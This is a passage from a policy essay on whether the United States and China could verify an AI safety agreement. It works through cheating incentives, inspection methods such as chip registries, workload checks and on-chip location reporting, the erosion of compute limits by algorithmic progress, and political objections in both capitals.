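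The scientists seem to have recognised this. In Venice in September 2024 they asked governments to fund research on verification and to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that others could verify. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen unofficial discussions of AI since 2023. Such meetings can produce definitions that diplomats later use.

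| Plan | What China would have to accept | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | a halt, inspections, limits on research | the same halt in America, an equal vote |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | the threat of American sabotage | freedom to threaten the same |
| Amodei | rising limits while chip controls stay | American limits in return, less risk of an accident |
| Center for American Progress | talks on pace, publication of safety research | information about American incidents and methods |
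| International Dialogues on AI Safety | five red lines | the same red lines for American companies |

### When does cheating pay?

A small model shows how good the checks have to be. Suppose a government that keeps an agreement gets 0. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains g. If the others catch it, it loses L, through sanctions or because they resume the race. With a probability p of being caught, cheating brings on average:

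(1 − p) × g − p × L

Keeping the deal pays when this is less than zero, which means:

p > g / (g + L)

With g = 3 and L = 9, p must be above 3/12, or 0.25. If inspectors catch 20% of cheats, cheating brings 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6, so it pays. If they catch 30%, it brings −0.6. A larger prize raises the threshold:

| Gain from undetected cheating (g), with L = 9 | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
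| 0.5 | 5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 81 | 90% |

A ban on AI help with biological weapons belongs near the top of the table because neither government would gain much by breaking it. If leaders believe the winner takes everything, a limit on AI self-improvement should rank near the bottom. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Leaders who talk like this make an agreement harder to keep, because they show the other side how much they would gain by cheating.

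The model leaves out the danger of the AI itself. If cheating also carried a 15% chance of a disaster in which the cheater lost 10, the gain of 3 would shrink to 1.5 and the threshold would fall from 25% to 14%. If the loss were 20, the gain would disappear and the deal would need no inspectors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller model on this idea. Two states choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. At lower levels of fear, both may race, or the leader may pause while the other tries to overtake. In a fourth case, both would like to pause but neither trusts the other to.

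In the model, two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. Sinha uses the model to argue against Amodei that only greater fear of catastrophe, not a shortage of chips, would stop the country that is behind from racing. This overstates the case because the model counts computing power as part of the gap between the states, and chip controls could make the weaker one less likely to win. The model's result also depends on how much real leaders fear a catastrophe. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

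The length of a secret project also affects whether inspectors catch it before it finishes, after which catching it is of little use. If they have a 10% chance of catching it each month, they have a 27% chance of catching a three-month project in time and a 47% chance of catching a six-month one.

False alarms are another complication. Suppose a country cheats in 10 years out of 100, and inspectors detect the cheating in 6 of those years but also raise a false alarm in 9 of the 90 honest years. Then 9 of their 15 alarms would be false. Governments would hesitate to impose the full penalty on such evidence, and a smaller L raises the threshold again. They could first respond to an alarm by demanding an inspection, which is much safer than sabotage.

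### How inspectors would check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveys ten methods and gives a precedent for each, along with a way an adversary might evade it. No single method is enough, so each government would probably combine its own intelligence with access that the other side allows.

The first step is a **chip registry**, in which each country declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Factories record the serial numbers of new chips, and owners report every sale or breakdown. Inspectors compare the declarations with production and customs records. They could check Nvidia's chips fairly well, because few companies make the chips and their memory. Huawei's output would be harder to count without access to Chinese factories, and smugglers would have no reason to register the chips they have already brought in.

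Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras so that nobody could move the hardware unseen. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They often recommend physical access where the verification technology isn't ready.

Each side would use satellites and power data to find undeclared sites. A site as large as Meta's in New Mexico is hard to hide, but one with 5,000 H100s might need only about 7 MW, no more than many factories use. Sinha adds that a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. He compares this with the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

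Inspectors therefore also need **workload checks**. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so its owner could hide the run in 1% of that time. A run the size of Grok 4's would fill the whole site for months, so a high limit is much easier to check than MIRI's low one.

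A cruder method, which doesn't require looking at the code, is to connect 128 chips closely to each other but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips can still efficiently run models that answer users' questions, but they can't exchange enough data with other groups to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods.

**On-chip reporting** would reduce the need for visits. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world and signing each answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 km from the server. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A more ambitious design adds a secure processor that records what the chip is doing and destroys itself if someone tampers with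 it. China may resist devices like these in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20.

**Whistleblowers and interviews** can reveal things that technical monitoring can't, such as a secret project or a banned line of research. But a researcher in Beijing who reported a state project to foreigners would take a far greater risk than one in San Francisco, so this method would be better at detecting American violations than Chinese ones.

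The estimates of readiness in the table rest largely on Scher and Thiergart's work from November 2024.

| Check | What it detects | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | missing or undeclared chips | total computing power, suppliers | partly ready; old and smuggled chips are gaps |
| Data-centre inspection | false declarations, removed chips | layout, hardware, military customers | ready if governments allow access |
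| Satellites and power data | large undeclared sites | little beyond size and place | in use, but can't identify the work |
| Workload checks | forbidden training runs | code, training data, model design | simple records possible; trusted sites need development |
| On-chip reporting | location, later also type of work | rough location; more if someone breaks the security | years of development for most designs |
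| Whistleblowers and interviews | secret projects, banned research | anything the person knows | ready, but weak without protection |

Amodei's **embedded evaluators** could watch training itself, which outside methods do badly. He compares them to banking supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha replies that the state employs bank supervisors, whereas Anthropic invites its own evaluators and can redact some of what they write. For an agreement with China, the evaluators would have to answer to both governments or to a neutral body, such as the institution that the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call want the UN to study. American companies would then have to show their most valuable methods to people whom Beijing also trusted.

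### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Limits on compute become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train could be matched in three years with about 4 × 10²². The 16 chips that the proposed treaty would let anyone keep could perform that many operations in about ten weeks.

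Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven on its own. Another such jump could shorten an agreement's useful life by two years before anyone amended the text.

Smaller sites complicate verification even without new algorithms, because if a developer divides a training run among several data centres, inspectors have to watch all of them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in six days, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

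Governments could lower the limit every year, but after five years at the historical rate it would be below 10²² operations, which universities and small companies can easily reach. MIRI would restrict the research instead. This is logical, but research is harder to inspect than chips, because a new idea may need only a few people and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview many of them, but this would intrude on ordinary science, and AI systems that do research would make a list of people less useful.

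Checks on compute would still give the parties more time. They work best in the first few years of an agreement and against the largest training runs, where a new frontier ability is most likely to appear first. A longer agreement would also need tests of what models can do, since a small model with a dangerous ability is as much of a problem as a large one.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

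American sceptics expect China to cheat, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty had no inspections. A deal also doesn't require Chinese goodwill. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the Party probably fears American laboratories more than its own. Some Chinese statements also favour rules, such as Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025, quoted by MIRI, against "reckless competition among countries". None of this proves that China would comply, and Thorbecke notes that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety evaluation with a release over the past year. American negotiators should assume that China might cheat and choose commitments whose violation they could detect in time.

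Chinese officials have as much reason to doubt Washington. The state broadcaster's post said the United States should first prove that the rules work on its own companies. Sinha writes that Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and a later president could abandon a less formal agreement, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

The Center for American Progress replies that Washington already restricts American models more than Chinese ones. The federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and its framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. An Illinois law will also require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. These examples show that the American government can control its companies, but not that it would keep doing so for China's sake. A domestic law requiring the same tests as the agreement would reassure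 Beijing more than a presidential promise, because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

The hardest objection for Washington to answer is that a freeze would lock in the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The threat would make refusal worse for China but wouldn't remove the objection, and China has spent years preparing for American technology controls.

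MIRI's treaty comes closer to an answer because its ceiling is the same for both countries and low enough that extra chips would not help anyone train a larger model. But it still allows people to use existing models, and American companies have the best ones and far more chips to run them on. China would therefore probably ask for more chips to run models, under inspection, in return for agreeing. Amodei's plan rules this out. A compromise could allow sales only to monitored sites, where inspectors could check that buyers did not use the chips for forbidden training runs.
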